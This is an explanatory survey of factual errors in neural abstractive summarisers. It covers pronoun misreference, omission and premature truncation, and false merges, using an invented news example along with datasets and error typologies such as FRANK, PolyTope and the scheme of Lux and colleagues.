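# Pronoun, truncation and clause-merging errors in neural abstractive summarisation

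## How does a neural summariser write, and what counts as a factual error?

In automatic summarisation, a computer program produces a short text that keeps the main content of a longer one, called the source. Extractive summarisation copies sentences unchanged from the source, while abstractive summarisation writes new ones. Since 2015, researchers have built abstractive systems from neural networks, which are large mathematical functions. A training procedure adjusts a network's numerical settings, called parameters, using many examples. These systems write fluently, but their summaries can still lead readers to believe something the source does not support.

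Some of these false beliefs come from invented names or figures. Others need no invention. A pronoun can point to the wrong person or to nobody, a sentence can lose words on which its truth depended, and clauses from different places can join into a false statement. A made-up news item of four sentences is enough to show all of this:

> Treasurer Anna Reyes resigned on Monday. Her deputy, Maria Hale, was charged with fraud in March. She denies the charge. Reyes will not face charges unless new evidence emerges.

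A summariser might reduce it to "Anna Reyes resigned on Monday. She denies the charge." Both sentences appear almost word for word in the source, but there "she" follows a sentence about Hale, who is its antecedent (the earlier expression that a pronoun stands for). The summary omits Hale, so readers will take "she" to mean Reyes, who does not face that charge. This error is called pronoun misreference. If the summary were only "She denies the charge", "she" would be a dangling pronoun, one with no antecedent in the summary, and readers would at least notice that something was missing.

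The summary sentence "Reyes will not face charges" leaves out a condition that the source attaches. This is an omission, in which words disappear from inside a source statement or from its end while the rest stays. Premature truncation could also produce this sentence. In that case, the output ends before the statement is complete because the model produced its stop signal too early or reached a length limit. Truncation can leave a visibly broken sentence, such as "Reyes will not face charges unless". Here the cut falls where a sentence can end, so the result reads well but gives readers a false belief.

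Fusion means building one summary sentence from two or more source sentences. The result can be correct, as in "Anna Reyes, whose deputy denies a fraud charge, resigned on Monday", which draws on three source sentences. A fusion that states something the source does not support is a false merge. "Anna Reyes was charged with fraud in March" is a false merge that takes its subject from one source sentence and everything else from the next.

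### One token at a time

Neural summarisers work on tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). An algorithm builds the vocabulary by frequency, so common words get their own tokens, while rarer words, including many surnames, are split into pieces.

The first generation of neural summarisers used the sequence-to-sequence model, which Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) built for translation in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*. An encoder processes the input one token at a time and turns it into numbers. A decoder starts from those numbers and produces the output, also one token at a time. In the 2014 system, all the decoder's information about the input came from the encoder's final state of 8,000 numbers, which is workable for a sentence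 but restrictive for a news article.

Attention eases this bottleneck. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) describes a summariser whose encoder keeps a separate representation for every source word. At each step, the attention component gives the source words weights that add up to one, and the model uses the weighted average of their representations to help predict the next word. To produce "beat" in a football summary, for instance, the model may put its weight on "victorious" and "win" in the article. In the Reyes story, the decoder needs to put its weight on "Maria Hale" when it names the person charged. The weights depend on learned parameters, and no rule of grammar or logic ensures that they fall on the right name.

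See and colleagues also added a copy mechanism, which can reproduce a word from the source instead of choosing one from the model's vocabulary. Their baseline had a fixed vocabulary of 50,000 words that did not include the name of the Nigerian president, Muhammadu Buhari, so it wrote a placeholder in place of his name. It also wrote that his administration was confident it could "destabilize nigeria's economy", roughly the opposite of what the article said. The model with the copy mechanism got the name right, but a model that copies a name correctly can still attach the wrong statement to it.

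Whatever the internal design, the decoder's product at each step is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Write *X* for the source and *Y* for a summary made of *T* tokens. The probability of the whole summary is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the source and on the tokens already written:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid X, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

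The last of these tokens is the end token, a special symbol that marks the end of the output. Sutskever and colleagues required one at the end of every training sentence, which lets the model assign probabilities to outputs of any length. The model predicts the end token in the same way as any other token, and no separate component checks whether the statement is complete. After "Reyes will not face charges", the model assigns some probability to "unless" and some to a full stop, and after a full stop it assigns some to the end token.

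A decoding method turns a model's lists of probabilities into text. In a made-up example with one token per word, suppose a model gives "Reyes" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "Hale" 0.4. The most likely word after "Reyes" is "resigned", at 0.4, and the most likely word after "Hale" is "was", at 0.9.

- Greedy decoding takes the likeliest token at every step. It opens with "Reyes resigned", whose probability is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.
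- Beam search keeps several candidate outputs and returns the one with the best score. With room for two candidates it holds on to "Hale" as well, finds that "Hale was" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and ranks that opening first. When a candidate reaches the end token, the procedure sets it aside as finished. Beam search usually finds more probable texts than greedy decoding does, with no guarantee of finding the most probable one.
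- Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so "Hale" would open four summaries in ten.

Pure sampling sometimes picks an implausible token. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) supposes that implausible tokens together hold about 3% of the probability at each step. A summary of 56 tokens would then have an 82% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.97⁵⁶), and every later token would depend on it. Practical systems therefore trim the list of possible tokens before drawing one. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.95. A setting called temperature makes likely tokens even more likely or evens out the probabilities.

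Beam search was long the usual choice for summarisers, and See and colleagues used it with four candidates. In *Beyond Tokens*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) still consider it a good fit for summarisation, where the length of the output is fairly predictable. But according to Aboulalaâ, conversational systems no longer use it and instead sample with temperature and top-p. A fault that older studies traced to beam search therefore need not occur in a chat assistant. But an assistant that samples can produce a correct summary on one run and a false merge on the next, from the same source and request.

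Most language models are now decoder-only. An encoder-decoder has one attention module for relations within the input, another for relations within the output and a third linking the two, whereas a decoder-only model has a single module for all of them (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*). The instruction, the source and the summary so far form one sequence, which the decoder-only model continues. Each token's representation therefore depends only on what comes before it, while an encoder can also use what comes after. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shift mostly to the success of the GPT models, not to any failing of the older design, and their own encoder-decoders matched the decoder-only models once both had been trained to follow instructions. The product formula above holds for both designs, and both generate each token based on the ones already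 written.

### What training rewards

A summariser learns from pairs of a source and a reference summary, usually written by a person. At each position of the reference, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty.

The penalty depends only on that one probability. Suppose the reference begins "Hale was charged". One model gives "Hale" 0.6 and puts the remaining 0.4 on "Deputy", the start of a valid paraphrase. Another also gives "Hale" 0.6 but puts the remaining 0.4 on "Reyes". Both incur the same penalty for that word, 0.51, though the second model has a fair chance of naming the wrong woman as the person charged. Aboulalaâ makes the general point that no term in the objective refers to the world or to truth. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had made a narrower point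 about summarisers in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, that maximising the likelihood of reference summaries does not necessarily reward faithfulness to the source.

Training does encourage accuracy, but indirectly. If the references are accurate, a model can reliably predict the name in them only by keeping track of who did what in the source. But during training the decoder receives the reference's own earlier words at each step, while in use it receives the words it has already written, which may be wrong. Once it has written "Anna Reyes was", it must continue from there, and the only word that follows "was" in the Reyes story is "charged".

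Current models go through a further training stage that uses human feedback to reward preferred answers. This can favour accurate summaries if the people giving the feedback notice the inaccurate ones.

### Faithful and true

A summary is faithful if the source supports it, whether or not it is true of the world. If the newspaper got the day wrong and Reyes resigned on Sunday, the summary "Anna Reyes resigned on Monday" is false but still faithful. If a summariser adds that she had held office for six years, which the article doesn't mention, the addition is unfaithful even if it is true. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) describe the article as the "world" against which one judges the facts in a summary. "Factual error" in this field therefore usually means a claim that the source doesn't support.

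Maynez and colleagues divide such failures into intrinsic errors, which misrepresent material from the source, and extrinsic errors, which add material that the source does not contain. Neither category includes paraphrases or anything a reader could infer from the source. People often describe intrinsic errors as contradictions and extrinsic errors as unsupported additions, which is nearly right. "Anna Reyes was charged with fraud in March" is intrinsic and contradicts the source, according to which she will not face charges unless new evidence emerges. "Reyes will not face charges" is also intrinsic, but it contradicts the source less clearly because it settles a question that the source left open. The misdirected "she" is intrinsic too, while the six years in office would be extrinsic.

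Researchers disagree about whether a true addition should count as an error. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept additions that improved the summary and agreed with background knowledge, but noted that the field had no consensus. Counting every addition as an error can mislead. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent language models on five datasets. On the science news dataset, the human summaries scored below the models' average when checkers consulted only the source, but recovered when checkers could also consult outside knowledge. The writers had added explanations of technical terms, as their task invited them to. This dispute hardly affects the Reyes errors, which misreport the people and conditions in the source instead of adding background.

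### Two collections of news

Most of the older evidence comes from two datasets, and they differ in ways that affect which errors can show up.

CNN/DailyMail was first built to test machine reading comprehension. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) collected about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, and turned the bullet-point summaries that both sites print with their stories into fill-in-the-blank questions. Nallapati and colleagues later adapted the collection for summarisation by using the bullet points as the reference summary. The version that See and colleagues used has 287,226 training pairs, with articles averaging 781 tokens and summaries averaging 56 tokens, or three to four sentences.

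*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary. The articles average 431 words and the summaries 23. XSum requires far more rewriting than CNN/DailyMail. In XSum, 36% of the words in the summaries do not occur in the article, compared with 17% for both CNN and the Daily Mail. For two-word sequences, the figures are 83% and about 54%. A system trained on CNN/DailyMail can do well by copying passages, but one trained on XSum has to write new sentences.

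XSum is flawed, though, because many of its reference summaries contain details that are missing from the source text. Each summary is the article's own introductory sentence, which the dataset's makers separated from the text below, and journalists do not always repeat its details further down. One summary, for example, mentions Zac Goldsmith contesting the "2016" London mayoral election, but the year appears nowhere in the remaining article. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators check the references for 500 articles, and in 76.9% of them all three marked at least one word as unsupported. Extrinsic errors appeared in 73.1% of the references and intrinsic errors in 7.4%. So a model that learns XSum well also learns to add facts that it cannot get from the source.

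The same study covered four summarisers of the period, now of historical interest. Between 17% and 20% of their summaries contained an intrinsic error, compared with 7.4% of human-written summaries. The system with a copy mechanism had the fewest extrinsic errors and the most intrinsic ones. Intrinsic error rates differed little between systems, so this is weak evidence about the effect of copying, but it fits the idea that a model can take all its words from the source and still combine them wrongly.

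XSum is of little use for studying pronoun errors. Pagnoni and colleagues had annotators label errors in summaries from XSum and CNN/DailyMail, and found no errors of reference between sentences in the XSum outputs because each output was one sentence long. Such an error requires at least two sentences, as in "Anna Reyes resigned on Monday. She denies the charge", where the reader takes "she" to be the person named in the previous sentence. Evidence on this kind of misreference has to come from CNN/DailyMail or other multi-sentence summaries, while omissions and false merges can turn up in either collection.

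## How have researchers classified these errors?

The split into intrinsic and extrinsic errors puts all the pronoun, omission and merging errors from the Reyes story in one class, so it is little help in working out why a summariser makes them or which ones readers will notice. In 2020 and 2021, three research groups published finer schemes, called typologies or taxonomies, and each group labelled hundreds of summaries by hand. The systems they examined date from 2019 or earlier, so the error rates below are out of date, but researchers still use and adapt the categories.

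### How the error arose and what readers make of it

Lux, Sappelli and Larson (2020), in *Truth or Error?*, based their categories on the output of four systems trained to summarise on CNN/DailyMail. Two of them, the pointer-generator (See and colleagues' model with the copy mechanism) and FAST-ABS-RL (which picks sentences from the source and then rewrites them), were trained only on that dataset. The other two, Transformer-LM and BertSum, started from language models pretrained on thousands of books.

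The team drew 30 summaries from each system and printed every sentence on a card, with the source article above it. Six news experts, one of them an author, sorted the 393 cards into piles of similar errors, then split and merged the piles until the groups were stable. On review, the authors noticed that some piles grouped errors by how they looked on the surface and others by their consequences, so they gave each faulty sentence two labels.

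One label records how the system used words from the source:

- Omission means copying from a source sentence but leaving out necessary words, as in "Reyes will not face charges".
- Wrong combination means joining words from several source sentences into an erroneous one, as in "Anna Reyes was charged with fraud in March".
- Fabrication means adding new words that cause an error, such as the claim that Reyes had held office for six years.
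- Lack of rewriting means keeping a source sentence that needed changes in its new setting. The typical case is a pronoun whose antecedent did not make it into the summary, as in "She denies the charge".

The other label records the effect on meaning, in six categories. Three cover malformed sentences, which readers notice are broken. These sentences may be ungrammatical, nonsensical, or grammatical but impossible to interpret. The other three cover misleading sentences, which read well but can give readers a false belief. These sentences may contradict the source, lack support in it, or imply something different from it. For example, "Hale was charged with fraud. Reyes resigned" suggests that the charge led to the resignation, a link that isn't in the Reyes article.

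Neither label determines the other. An omission can leave the malformed "Reyes will not face charges unless" or the misleading "Reyes will not face charges". Lack of rewriting can leave a pronoun with no antecedent or one that appears to refer to the wrong antecedent.

To test the typology, three of its authors labelled the summaries of 30 articles by all four systems, without knowing which system had written which. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed share of agreement, $p_o$, with the share expected by chance, $p_e$:

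$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of zero means agreement no better than chance, and one means perfect agreement. Agreement was moderate, at 0.44 for the effect on meaning and 0.46 for the use of source words. Suppose two annotators each find fault with one sentence in five. They would agree on 68% of sentences by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), and a kappa of 0.44 would mean that they agreed on about 82%.

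The annotators disagreed mostly about whether a sentence contained an error, and much less about which kind it was. At least one annotator overlooked 14 misleading sentences, many of which looked plausible. In another 20 cases, one annotator considered a sentence misleading and the other two accepted it. So the categories were more reliable than the kappas suggest, at least when used by their designers.

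One annotator then labelled the summaries of 170 more articles, bringing the total to 800 summaries with roughly 2,600 sentences. Most of the labels reflect one person's judgement.

| System | Malformed sentences | Misleading sentences | Summaries with any error | Summaries with a misleading sentence | Sentences per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 11% | 4% | 38% | 12% | 2.9 |
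| FAST-ABS-RL | 16% | 8% | 73% | 32% | 4.9 |
| Transformer-LM (pretrained) | 8% | 11% | 38% | 19% | 2.3 |
| BertSum (pretrained) | 7% | 8% | 39% | 23% | 3.3 |

The pointer-generator and BertSum had the same share of faulty sentences, 15%, but about a quarter of the pointer-generator's faulty sentences were misleading, compared with more than half of BertSum's. Pretraining had made the sentences better formed but not more faithful. The two pretrained systems also omitted less and fabricated more. Wrong combinations and lack of rewriting were about equally common in all four systems, so pretraining did not visibly reduce false merges or stranded pronouns.

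FAST-ABS-RL has a far higher share of faulty summaries than the other systems, but much of the difference comes from the length of its summaries. If 24% of sentences are faulty and errors fall at random, a summary of 4.9 sentences has a 74% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.76⁴·⁹), and the observed figure was 73%. Lux and colleagues also compared each summary sentence with the most similar sentence in its source, and found that the half with less overlap were more than twice as likely to mislead. A system can therefore lower its error rate by writing shorter summaries or copying more from the source.

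### Which part of the statement is wrong

Pagnoni and colleagues took the seven categories of their typology, FRANK, from linguistics. In frame semantics, a statement describes an event or state through a predicate (what happens), its main participants, and circumstances such as time and place. Three categories cover errors in these parts, one for each. Two more cover errors in the connections between statements, and the last two cover statements that readers cannot check against the source. The examples here come from the Reyes story.

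| Category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate error | The action or relation | "Anna Reyes was dismissed on Monday." |
| Entity error | A main participant, or an attribute of one | "Anna Reyes was charged with fraud in March." |
| Circumstance error | Time, place, manner or modality | "Anna Reyes resigned in March." |
| Coreference error | A pronoun or other reference has a wrong antecedent or none | "Anna Reyes resigned on Monday. She denies the charge." |
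| Discourse link error | The order or the causal link between statements | "Anna Reyes resigned because police had charged her deputy." |
| Out-of-article error | The source does not contain the information | "Anna Reyes had held office for six years." |
| Grammatical error | The grammar is so bad that the sentence means nothing | "Reyes resigned was the charge." |

Pagnoni and colleagues recruited crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who had to score 85% on a qualifying test. The workers labelled summaries from five systems for 250 CNN/DailyMail articles and from four systems for 250 XSum articles, a total of 2,250 summaries containing 4,942 sentences. Three workers read each sentence in the context of its whole summary, decided whether it was factual and, if not, chose one or more error categories. The group later used these labels to test automatic metrics of factuality.

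The workers' agreement on whether a sentence was factual had a Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two annotators, of 0.58, and 91% of them sided with the majority. When all three rejected a sentence, they agreed less on the category of error, with a kappa of 0.39. On a small sample, the majority verdict matched an expert's almost perfectly, at 0.86. The workers were therefore better at spotting faulty sentences than at classifying the errors, so the breakdown by category is less reliable than the totals.

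Overall, 60% of the summaries contained at least one error. The figure was 43% for CNN/DailyMail and 92% for XSum. Out-of-article errors were the most common type in the XSum summaries, as one would expect of systems trained on references with many unsupported details.

The XSum outputs contained almost no errors of the two types that concern connections between statements, because each output was a single sentence. Dangling pronouns can occur within one sentence, but they were also rare, probably because the reference summaries are the opening sentences of news stories, which usually introduce people by name or description.

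For CNN/DailyMail, Pagnoni and colleagues concluded that cross-sentence errors made up a larger share of the errors in the two pretrained systems, BertSum and BART, than in the others. Their figures only partly support this. In the table below, the three middle columns show the share of faulty summaries that had each type of error. These shares can add up to more than 100% because one summary may contain several types. Multiplying them by the share of all summaries that were faulty gives the approximate rates in the last two columns.

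| System | Faulty summaries | With an entity error | With a coreference error | With a discourse link error | Entity errors per 100 summaries | Coreference errors per 100 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence | 74.8% | 46% | 15% | 5% | 34 | 11 |
| Bottom-Up | 62.6% | 56% | 17% | 9% | 35 | 11 |
| Pointer-generator | 26.5% | 46% | 39% | 0% | 12 | 10 |
| BertSum (pretrained) | 27.2% | 37% | 23% | 3% | 10 | 6 |
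| BART (pretrained) | 23.8% | 25% | 33% | 4% | 6 | 8 |

The combined share of cross-sentence errors is not consistently higher in pretrained models. Among these, it is 37% for BART and 26% for BertSum. Among models without pretraining, it is 39% for the pointer-generator, the highest of all, 26% for Bottom-Up and 20% for the plain sequence-to-sequence model.

The coreference share grew mainly because other errors became rarer, as the last two columns show. Between the sequence-to-sequence model and BART, entity errors fell from about 34 to 6 per 100 summaries, while coreference errors fell only from 11 to 8. The pointer-generator's coreference share was similarly high because it often copied entire sentences from CNN/DailyMail articles. A copied sentence keeps its facts correct, but it also keeps pronouns that may refer to something outside the summary. With 250 articles per system, the fall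 in entity errors is too large to be due to chance, but the fall in coreference errors could easily be.

### Are cross-sentence errors rare?

A later study, *FRSUM* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), suggests instead that these errors are rare. It proposed a training method meant to make summarisers more faithful and evaluated it with FRANK's categories, but grouped coreference, discourse link and grammatical errors as "other" because they "seldomly appear in generated summaries". In 100 CNN/DailyMail summaries by T5, another pretrained model, two professional annotators found an average of 30 errors, of which only 0.5 fell under "other". By contrast, FRANK's figures for BART imply that about eight summaries in 100 contain a coreference error, which is only one of the three types grouped under "other".

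T5 may have been better with pronouns than BART, but the annotation more likely explains a gap this large. Missing antecedents are unusually easy to overlook. When two of FRANK's workers labelled something a coreference error and the third disagreed, the third had seen no error in 69.7% of cases, far more often than for any other category. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that people who have just read the article fill in the antecedent without noticing that the summary lacks it, and their workers did so despite a warning in the instructions. The annotators in the T5 study had also read the article. They had no separate category for such errors, and the example Wu and colleagues give for "other" is a grammatical error. Their low count is therefore weak evidence that the errors were rare.

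The assumption has nevertheless shaped later work. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) merged several earlier typologies and dropped discourse errors on the grounds that they were uncommon and absent from most of its datasets. That left four classes, covering intrinsic and extrinsic errors in noun phrases and in predicates. *Where did you get that?* (2025) adapted FRANK to check summary statements against the source passages that supposedly support them, and its list includes neither cross-sentence category. But *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (2024) kept all seven categories. If a scheme has no category for an error, datasets labelled with that scheme will appear not to contain the error, and the next team to merge schemes will have even less reason to include it.

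### PolyTope and the problem of severity

PolyTope, the third of the early schemes, adapts a framework for judging the quality of human writing and translation. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2020) used it in *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* to assess ten systems' summaries of the same 150 CNN/DailyMail articles. It has five types of accuracy issue: unnecessary additions, omissions, intrinsic inaccuracies, extrinsic inaccuracies, and swaps between positive and negative. It also has three types of fluency issue: duplication, word form and word order.

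Annotators also mark which part of the sentence is affected, such as the subject or a function word. A fixed table gives the severity for each combination of the two labels. Minor, major and critical errors count for 1, 5 and 10 points, and the final score is 100 minus the points per 100 words. BART scored 89.37, while the human reference summaries scored 96.41.

Neither of the other two schemes weighs errors in this way. The idea is useful because a wrong name usually does more harm than a wrong article, but fixed rules based on grammar can misjudge the harm. Omitted function words, which here include auxiliary verbs, always count as minor. If a summary turned "Prosecutors may charge Reyes" into "Prosecutors charge Reyes", the loss of "may" could count as minor, although it turns a possibility into a fact. Only a lost or added "not" has its own category, which is always critical.

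PolyTope also defines "omission" differently from Lux and colleagues. In PolyTope, the summary leaves out a key point of the article, whereas for Lux and colleagues, a statement loses words on which its truth depends. PolyTope's counts of 115 omissions for BART and 329 for the basic sequence-to-sequence model therefore measure how well the systems selected content, and cannot be compared with omission rates that use the other definition.

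False merges fall under intrinsic inaccuracy. Huang and colleagues give the example of a railway station that is 10 kilometres from an exhibition centre and 3 kilometres from a university. The summary puts it 3 kilometres from the exhibition centre. Both details come from one source sentence, but the mistake is the same as when a summary wrongly combines details from two sentences.

The three schemes give very different error rates for the same systems. PolyTope recorded two intrinsic inaccuracies and no extrinsic ones in 150 BART summaries, while FRANK's annotators found errors in almost a quarter of BART's summaries. BertSum had seven intrinsic inaccuracies in PolyTope, affecting at most 5% of its summaries, but FRANK's annotators found errors in 27% of its summaries, and Lux and colleagues found a misleading sentence in 23%. All three groups used CNN/DailyMail, though not the same articles.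 Part of the gap comes from the categories, since PolyTope has no obvious category for a pronoun without an antecedent and FRANK also counts incomprehensible grammar as a factual error. The rest presumably comes from how strict the annotators were.

### Where the three errors belong

Later schemes have introduced new names for these errors. In *TofuEval*, Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) had professional linguists check 1,479 summaries of interviews and city council meetings, written by five language models from 2023. One of their seven error types is "mis-referencing", where the summary attaches a property or event from the source to the wrong entity. For example, one summary describes the current fleet as over budget and overdue, when the speaker meant its replacement. The definition fits any false merge that changes the subject, although the name suggests pronouns. In practice, the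 category covers few pronoun errors, because the annotators did not have to mark errors that span more than one sentence.

"False concatenation" is also a category in *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which studies false claims in reviews of scientific papers. *HalluPeer* starts from nine broad categories adapted from Akbar and colleagues (2024), including attribution failure and overgeneralisation. A language model then inserts errors of each kind into reviews written by people, so the categories are used to create errors as well as to identify them.

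None of these schemes was designed around the three errors covered here: pronoun, truncation and clause-merging errors. The placements below are based on the schemes' definitions, or, for false concatenation, on the name.

| Scheme | Pronoun misreference and dangling pronouns | Premature truncation and omission | False merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux and colleagues (2020) | Lack of rewriting | Omission | Wrong combination |
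| PolyTope (2020) | No clear category | Omission, if a key point is lost; positive-negative aspect, if "not" is lost | Intrinsic inaccuracy |
| FRANK (2021) | Coreference error | No category of its own; circumstance, predicate or grammatical error, depending on the result | Mostly entity error; sometimes circumstance or discourse link error |
| TofuEval (2024) | Mis-referencing, but only within a sentence | Tense/modality error, opinion stated as fact, or nuanced meaning shift | Mis-referencing, if the subject changes |
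| HalluPeer (2026) | No category of its own | No category of its own; overgeneralisation comes closest | False concatenation |

Premature truncation shows most clearly what FRANK leaves out. If an output breaks off at "Reyes will not face charges unless", annotators might label it a grammatical error, but only if they find it meaningless, because the scheme tolerates minor grammatical faults. If it ends one word earlier, the sentence is grammatical but lacks its condition. One annotator could then label it a circumstance error, since FRANK includes modality among the circumstances, while another could label it a predicate error. The same event inside the model can therefore receive any of three labels, and readers cannot tell from the published labels how often it happened. Lux and colleagues group all these cases under omission, but they do not distinguish an output that stopped too soon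 from one that lost words in the middle, or an early end token from a length limit.

FRANK also splits false merges across several categories. "Anna Reyes was charged with fraud in March" is an entity error, because the charge is real but the person is wrong. "Anna Reyes resigned in March" also joins pieces of two source sentences, but it is a circumstance error. "Anna Reyes resigned because police had charged her deputy" is a discourse link error. Under Lux and colleagues' scheme, all three are wrong combinations. FRANK's entity category also includes errors that don't involve merging, such as swapping the participants within a single source sentence, so its entity error rate can't be used to estimate how often false merges occur.

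FRANK has a partial advantage for pronouns because it has a category made for them, whereas Lux and colleagues' "lack of rewriting" category also covers other failures to adapt a sentence. But FRANK groups dangling pronouns, which readers can notice, with pronouns that lead readers to the wrong person, while Lux and colleagues' second label separates the two.

Such mismatches occur across many tasks. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compare typologies from these tasks and describe the correspondences between categories as many-to-many and dependent on the task, the evidence and the annotation rules. *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries* (2024) tried to avoid the problem by reducing all error categories to five types, but still reported noisy labels because the datasets it combined had followed different standards.

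### Cause or effect

Classifying errors by their effect is useful to people who decide whether a summary is fit to publish, and to people who build automatic checkers and need to know how a false statement differs from its source. Many recent benchmarks go further and record only how a statement relates to the evidence. According to Belikova and Rykov, for example, the RAGTruth benchmark divides errors into conflicts with the source and baseless additions, each of which can be evident or subtle.

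Classifying errors by cause is more useful for repairing a summariser, because it groups errors that probably need the same remedy. If a developer adds a filter that rejects ungrammatical sentences, outputs like "Reyes will not face charges unless" disappear, and the system improves when measured by effect. But the model still stops too early just as often, and the filter lets through sentences that happen to break off at a grammatical point, which are the ones that mislead. A count of omissions would show that the fault remained. The comparison of BertSum with the pointer-generator is an example from real data, in which equal totals concealed a shift from omission to fabrication.

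The causes in these schemes are guesses, however, because annotators see the source and the summary but not how the model produced the summary. For example, deleting the words between "Anna Reyes" and "was charged" in the Reyes article gives "Anna Reyes was charged with fraud in March", so that sentence could be a wrong combination or one long omission. Similarly, a "she" that refers to the wrong person may appear because the model copied a sentence unchanged, which is a lack of rewriting, or because it replaced a name with a pronoun, which is rewriting.

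*Reference Matters* (2023) avoids guessing by classifying the repair. It compares a faulty summary with a corrected one and records whether the correction added, deleted or changed words, with a separate label for the content of the error. A program can do this by following explicit rules. "Reyes will not face charges" needs an addition, while "Anna Reyes was charged with fraud in March" needs a change of name. But a "she" that refers to the wrong person also needs a change, so the type of repair does not distinguish a pronoun error from a false merge. To find out what went wrong, researchers have to examine the model as it writes, for example by comparing the probabilities it gave to "unless" and to ending the sentence.

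## How does a pronoun come to point to the wrong person or to nobody?

The sentence "She denies the charge" can be true in one text and false in another, because "she" refers to whoever the surrounding sentences have introduced. Summarising changes that context. A summariser may copy a sentence containing a pronoun but leave out the one that named the person, or it may mention somebody else between the name and the pronoun. It may also choose one person where the source doesn't make clear who is meant. When the source is a conversation, it may replace "I" or "you" with the wrong speaker's name.

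### Copying the pronoun without the name

The Reyes story has four sentences:

1. Treasurer Anna Reyes resigned on Monday.
2. Her deputy, Maria Hale, was charged with fraud in March.
3. She denies the charge.
4. Reyes will not face charges unless new evidence emerges.

Suppose an extractive summariser scores each sentence for importance, has room for two and copies sentences 1 and 3 word for word. Readers will again take "she" to mean Reyes, who faces no charge. They will also assume that someone has charged Reyes, because the summary mentions "the charge" but leaves out sentence 2, which introduced it.

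This mistake is easy to make with the story because the antecedent of "she" in sentence 3 is in sentence 2, and the antecedent of "her" in sentence 2 is in sentence 1. Of the 15 ways to select one or more of the sentences and keep them in order, eight leave a pronoun without its antecedent, including four of the six two-sentence summaries. Some of these are fairly harmless. A summary made of sentences 2 and 4 opens with an unexplained "Her deputy", but most readers will guess from sentence 4 that Hale is Reyes's deputy. The misleading selections contain sentence 3 and a sentence about Reyes, but not sentence 2.

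An abstractive model, which writes a summary word by word, can also produce a pronoun without its antecedent. Once it has written "She", its attention may settle on sentence 3 of the source, where "She" is followed by "denies the charge", and those words become very probable. They can be just as probable when the summary has not mentioned Hale. The model takes its own earlier words as input, so it could learn to check for an antecedent, but no rule requires it to.

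Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, measured how often copying alone causes errors. They looked at anaphors, which are pronouns and phrases such as "the charge" that take their meaning from another part of the text. In what they call incorrect coreference, an anaphor refers to one thing in the source and another in the summary. In incomplete coreference, it has no antecedent in the summary, or more than one possible antecedent. Pronoun misreference mostly falls under incorrect coreference and dangling pronouns under incomplete coreference, but both categories also include noun phrases.

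Under these definitions, incorrect coreference is unsupported by the source, while incomplete coreference is technically supported but open to a wrong reading. In the example given, the source states that Jack eats an orange and John eats an apple, and the summary "He eats an apple" is faithful only if "he" means John.

One sentence in a CNN article about Mount Everest led to both errors. The article says that most climbers who try for the summit fail, that they leave their trash behind, and "That's why" an Indian army team plans to go up and collect it. One system dropped the part about trash, so the team seemed to be going because the climbers had failed. Another system's summary began with "That's why", so readers could not tell what "That" referred to.

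The study covered 1,600 summaries, which 16 extractive systems produced from 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Four annotators, two of them authors, labelled the summaries over about three months. Two annotators judged each summary independently and then resolved their disagreements about coreference. They found incorrect coreference in 63 summaries (3.9%) and incomplete coreference in 247 (15.4%). Overall, 30.3% of the summaries had at least one of these faults or of three other types, such as a "but" that no longer contrasts with anything.

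Incomplete coreference was about four times as common as misreference. A likely reason is that misreference requires a plausible wrong candidate. If the summary mentions no other woman, "she" refers to nobody, and readers will notice the gap.

The system with the fewest problems took the first three sentences of each article, which usually belong together. The two with the most were "oracles", which use the reference summary to choose the sentences or parts of sentences that share the most wording with it. They often picked from the middle of an article, where writers have already switched from names to pronouns. Developers commonly train extractive systems to imitate such selections, so the problem may extend beyond the oracles.

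Extractive summaries seem to have more of these faults than abstractive ones. Between 15% and 19% of the extractive ones had a coreference problem, depending on how far the two categories overlap, against about 8% for BART in the FRANK data. Part of the gap may come from the annotation. Zhang and colleagues asked about each error type separately and used a program to highlight related expressions in colour, which probably helped their annotators notice missing antecedents.

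Any method that takes sentences out of their context can produce these errors, however it chooses the sentences, and the problem predates neural networks. The 16 systems included TextRank, a 2004 method that ranks sentences by their links to other sentences. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier discussions of the problem. Nanba and Okumura proposed a system for revising extracts in 2000, and Gupta and Lehal described "dangling" anaphora in 2010, warning that extracts stitched together could lead readers to the wrong antecedent.

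### Learning from summaries that had a headline

Neural models may also learn to write dangling pronouns from their training data. The reference summaries in CNN/DailyMail are bullet points that originally appeared under a headline, which the dataset leaves out. Lux and colleagues point out that the summaries often rely on the headline, so some are hard to understand without it.

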